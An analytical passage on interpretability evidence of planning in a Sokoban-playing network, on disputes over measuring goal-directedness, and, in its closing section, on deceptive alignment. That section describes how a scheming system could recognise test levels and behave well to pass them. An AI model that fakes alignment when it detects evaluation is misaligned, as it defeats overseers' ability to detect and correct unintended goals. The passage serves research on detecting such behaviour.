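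A network may have a plan without having searched for it. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict the network's box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They also found that the figure it controls sometimes walks in circles early in a level, and that the network's plan is worse than usual when the circling starts and improves faster than usual while it lasts. Forcing the figure to wait for six steps eliminated about three-quarters of these early circles, so the network seems to have learned to circle to get more time to plan. But they found no sign that it assigns values to alternative plans and compares them, and concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search.

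A year later, some of the same researchers had a more detailed answer. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the network builds a plan. For each direction, it keeps sheets of numbers laid out like the board, which they call path channels. A high number on a "right" sheet means that a box on that square will go right. Building the plan involves several operations:

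- The picture of the board starts short stretches of path beside boxes and targets.
- Learned connections lengthen these stretches one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it.
- Where two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

When the researchers wiped the memory of the 59 path channels, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels does not fully explain this difference, because wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent. The researchers had trained the network on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they strengthened the path-lengthening connections by 40 per cent. Nobody could have worked out that adjustment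 from a description of the network as minimizing free energy.

Whether this counts as internal search depends on how strictly one defines search. The network generates alternatives, drops those that run into walls and ends up with one. But the alternatives are often only fragments of paths, and the network has no explicit score for a finished plan. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, but the path channels don't record this penalty. The network favours short routes only because a short path joins up sooner and suppresses its rival. It seems fair to call this a search with crude evaluation. The 2024 doubts were reasonable at the time, but the mechanism described later resolves most of them.

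This undermines placing model-free learners in the "reactive" grade, which is for systems that do not model the consequences of their actions. The Sokoban network learned part of such a model, because its connections encode where a push will move a box and which pushes are blocked by walls. It also works backwards from the targets, as systems in the "intentional" grade do. The grades may still be useful, but a system's training method does not determine its grade.

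None of this shows that the CoinRun policy plans. The policy is a feedforward network, so it cannot carry a half-finished plan from one moment to the next. It might still plan, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a feedforward network that plays Sokoban. Finding out would require examining the CoinRun policy's internals.

### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no experiment of this kind can measure goal-directedness as an objective property. They start from the difficulty of saying exactly what a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something to eat, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. Adding a condition to any list that describes a goal gives a slightly different goal, and the behaviour so far may fit both.

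They also doubt that examining a system's internals helps. Many different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, so they may share no common sign. Part of a goal can also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may successfully seek cheese while representing only something yellow. To illustrate the first problem, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw connection weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that measuring goal-directedness means measuring how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

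The experiment with 1,000 networks proves little. A network's weights completely determine its response to any input. If the two tasks required different responses, anyone could have told the networks apart by running them on a few examples, so the information was in the weights and the classifier failed to detect it. If the same responses worked for both tasks, there was no difference to find. The Sokoban researchers had more success because they studied activity during play and then tested their interpretation by changing that activity.

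Their argument has more force against the method proposed in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024). It counts a policy as more goal-directed if the policy is more likely to result from optimizing a reward that only a few states provide than from a less demanding process, such as picking a policy at random. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to tell whether a language model's training signal came from every word fragment in each passage or from only one, chosen at random. The classifier still worked on models trained with a different set of mathematics problems. But it detects how often the training gave feedback, and infrequent feedback could produce a bundle of heuristics as easily as a planner.

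Fine distinctions between possible goals are a problem, but experimenters can reduce it by testing them one at a time. Langosco and colleagues trained another policy to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more to it than shape. Some distinctions will always remain untested, but that is also true of a person who says they want cheese, and we don't usually conclude that the person wants nothing in particular.

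The results depend on a framework, but that doesn't make them arbitrary. The observer chooses which goals to compare, but not the scores. When the coin is equally often on either side, the simplified policy scores 0 for "the coin" and 0.37 for "the right-hand end". Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents, partly because the usual calculations become unmanageable when two mice have to guess each other's intentions.

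Their argument is more damaging to an account of purpose that relies on a single list of preferred observations. They cite a study of mice in which brain cells encoded progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal. If some animals work this way, a modeller can still write down preferred observations for them, but the brain may contain no corresponding store of preferences.

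### What follows for deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system with a goal its developers did not intend behaves well during training because it predicts they would otherwise change that goal. Xu and Rivera describe it as scheming against the training process, and treat it as hypothetical and particularly dangerous. Besides having an unintended goal, the system has to represent its own training, predict what will happen to it if it misbehaves, and choose good behaviour because of that prediction.

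The CoinRun policy has something like a wrong goal but shows no sign of meeting the rest of the definition. It ran past the coin the first time that doing so lost it the reward. The Sokoban network meets another part of the definition, since it chooses moves by working out where they lead. But its known plans concern boxes and squares, and nothing in the picture of the board indicates that it is being trained.

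A modeller can describe both networks as minimizing expected free energy relative to preferred observations. The same description would fit a network capable of planning a deception, with preferences that include keeping its present goal. In terms of odds,

odds after applying the label = odds before × P(label fits | could deceive) / P(label fits | could not).

If the label fits every network, the probability that it applies is 1 whether or not the network can plan a deception, so learning that it applies doesn't change the odds. Someone who thought there was a one in a hundred chance that a given network could plan a deception should still think so after learning that it "acts to realize its preferences". The fact that such talk is often mere relabelling isn't reassuring either, because a relabelled network may still contain a planner.

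The more demanding tests can change the odds, though some of them work less well here than they did for CoinRun. Moving the coin exposed the wrong goal because the policy behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing it. A deceptive system that recognized the new levels as a test could collect every coin and get a high score for the intended goal, since that goal would predict its actions very well. Arghal and colleagues similarly argue that a system with misaligned goals could produce aligned behaviour when that is useful to it. An intervention like the one on the Sokoban plans would give stronger evidence. Researchers would find where a network represents whether it is still being trained, change that representation, and see whether the good behaviour stops.
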